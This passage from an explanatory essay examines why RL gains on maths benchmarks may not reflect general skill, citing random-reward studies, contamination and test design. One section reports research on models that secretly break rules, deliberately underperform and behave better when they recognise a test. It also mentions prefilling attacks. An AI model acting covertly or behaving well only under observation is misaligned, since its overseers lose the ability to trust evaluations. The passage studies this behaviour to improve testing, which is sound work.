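A developer who trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on well-known problems and tests it on MATH-500 could therefore see a small gap just because training helped the model recall solutions to both sets.

### Gains from random rewards

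*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning can raise MATH-500 scores even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

Part of the explanation may be clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction. A token with a probability of 50% can reach both limits, 40% and 60%, so random pushes up and down roughly cancel out. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. Wu and colleagues show that this leaves a net upward push, so training with random rewards makes tokens that were already likely even more likely.

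Researchers disagree about what produces the gains. *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to useful habits from pretraining, particularly Qwen's tendency to reason in code. Wu and colleagues think the model is mainly recalling memorised answers. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 newly generated arithmetic problems and held out another 300. Performance on the held-out problems improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones.

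Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included test problems. But their experiment doesn't fully separate memory from ability. They say that clipping favours tokens the model is confident about, and that the model was less confident on the long arithmetic problems. The model might also have been confident on new problems of a kind it handled well, in which case random rewards could have helped without any memorised answers.

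The Minerva Math result is also hard to explain by contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) lists it and MATH-500 among the benchmarks with the largest changes under spurious rewards, yet the Qwen2.5 models could complete hardly any of Minerva Math's problems. Other results in the paper do support contamination. It found the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo, and accuracy on LiveMathBench rose only slightly.

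Some of the apparent gain may come from a low starting score. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a "spurious prompt" improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only recovered this difference. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting can achieve without training.

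*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another account, in which clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. The paper describes its training data as free of contamination.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens. When an instruction to solve the maths problem came before the random text, training with random rewards raised the held-out accuracy of an OLMo-2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The inputs contained no mathematics to learn from, so training must have made existing abilities easier to use.

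*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

Even if the debate stays unsettled, a developer can allow for these effects by training a second copy of the base model with random rewards. Suppose this copy gained 20 points on the invented outside set, and the copy trained with correct rewards gained 27. A model could then get most of the outside gain without learning anything from the pool's answers, so the small gap would be weak evidence that the pool had taught a general skill.

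### Dispositions and recognised tests

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as admitting a mistake when it would be easy to hide. Dispositions are harder to test than skills because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Recognising a test can lead a model to answer honestly, but it doesn't give the model the skill to solve a difficult equation.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, in 26 evaluations (more than 180 environments) designed to be far from the training data. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

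These are large improvements on unfamiliar scenarios, but the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. The researchers found evidence that awareness of being tested itself reduced covert actions, and that less aware models acted covertly more often. The researchers conclude that this awareness may account for some of the improvement.

An invented example shows how this could shrink a gap. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and in 15% of the others. Before training it recognises 20% of scenarios, so its overall rate is

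$$0.2\times2\%+0.8\times15\%=12.4\%$$

If training does nothing except teach the model to recognise 90% of scenarios as tests, its rate of covert action falls to 3.3%. If it recognises scenarios unlike its training data as easily as those that resemble it, both sets improve by 9.1 points and the gap in gains is zero. In ordinary use, where it sees no sign of a test, the model would still act covertly 15% of the time.

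Adding more outside scenarios won't reveal the problem if the model recognises them all as tests. Developers need scenarios that look like ordinary use, or experiments that change the model's belief about whether it is in a test.

In-distribution performance can also be a poor guide to how robust a disposition is. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo3-32B. After the same later training, one scored 53% and the other 21% on resistance to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer to get it to comply with a harmful request. Further pretraining improved in-distribution performance without making the model more resistant. They chose these checkpoints because one had done especially well on earlier tests and the other especially badly, so the difference is probably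 larger than usual.

### Checks that strengthen the inference

The developer can start by testing the model on data at several distances from the training pool. For the search model in *ProRetrieval*, human queries about the same products would be the nearest set, a new catalogue with the same fields would be farther away, and a database with unfamiliar fields would be farther still. Retention near 1 on all three would be much stronger evidence of a general skill than retention near 1 on only the first.

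Splitting each set's score by difficulty also helps. Chen and colleagues trained five copies of a model on MATH problems, each on a different difficulty level, and tested every copy on all five levels. The copies' average scores were almost identical, even though those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. An outside set with mostly easy problems would have hidden this weakness.

A model is much less likely to have memorised the answers to problems written after its training data ended. AIME 2025 meets this condition for Qwen2.5, but not for a model trained on text from 2026. New competitions are small and may differ in difficulty from older ones, so the developer still needs the base model's score. The developer can also generate problems, as Wu and colleagues did, in any number, but these usually come from only a few templates.

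Counterfactual variants change a problem so that a familiar answer or rule no longer works. The simplest kind changes a number. If Maya paid with a 50-dollar note in the earlier notebook problem, her change would be 38 dollars, and a model that had memorised the original answer of 8 would get it wrong. Other variants change a rule, as the earlier sales-tax version does, to test whether the model follows the stated conditions.

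In Chen and colleagues' test with false mathematical rules, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 64.2% on ordinary problems to 36.0% on the rewritten ones, a slightly smaller drop than the 7B model's. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Faulty problems therefore probably explain only a small part of the drop, but without base-model scores we can't tell whether training caused it.

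It also helps to include questions where a shortcut and the real skill lead to different answers. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the prompt gives solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, while one that does the subtraction answers 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this kind of question after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets remained stable throughout pretraining and did not show these swings, so a developer should run such tests on the exact checkpoint they plan to use.
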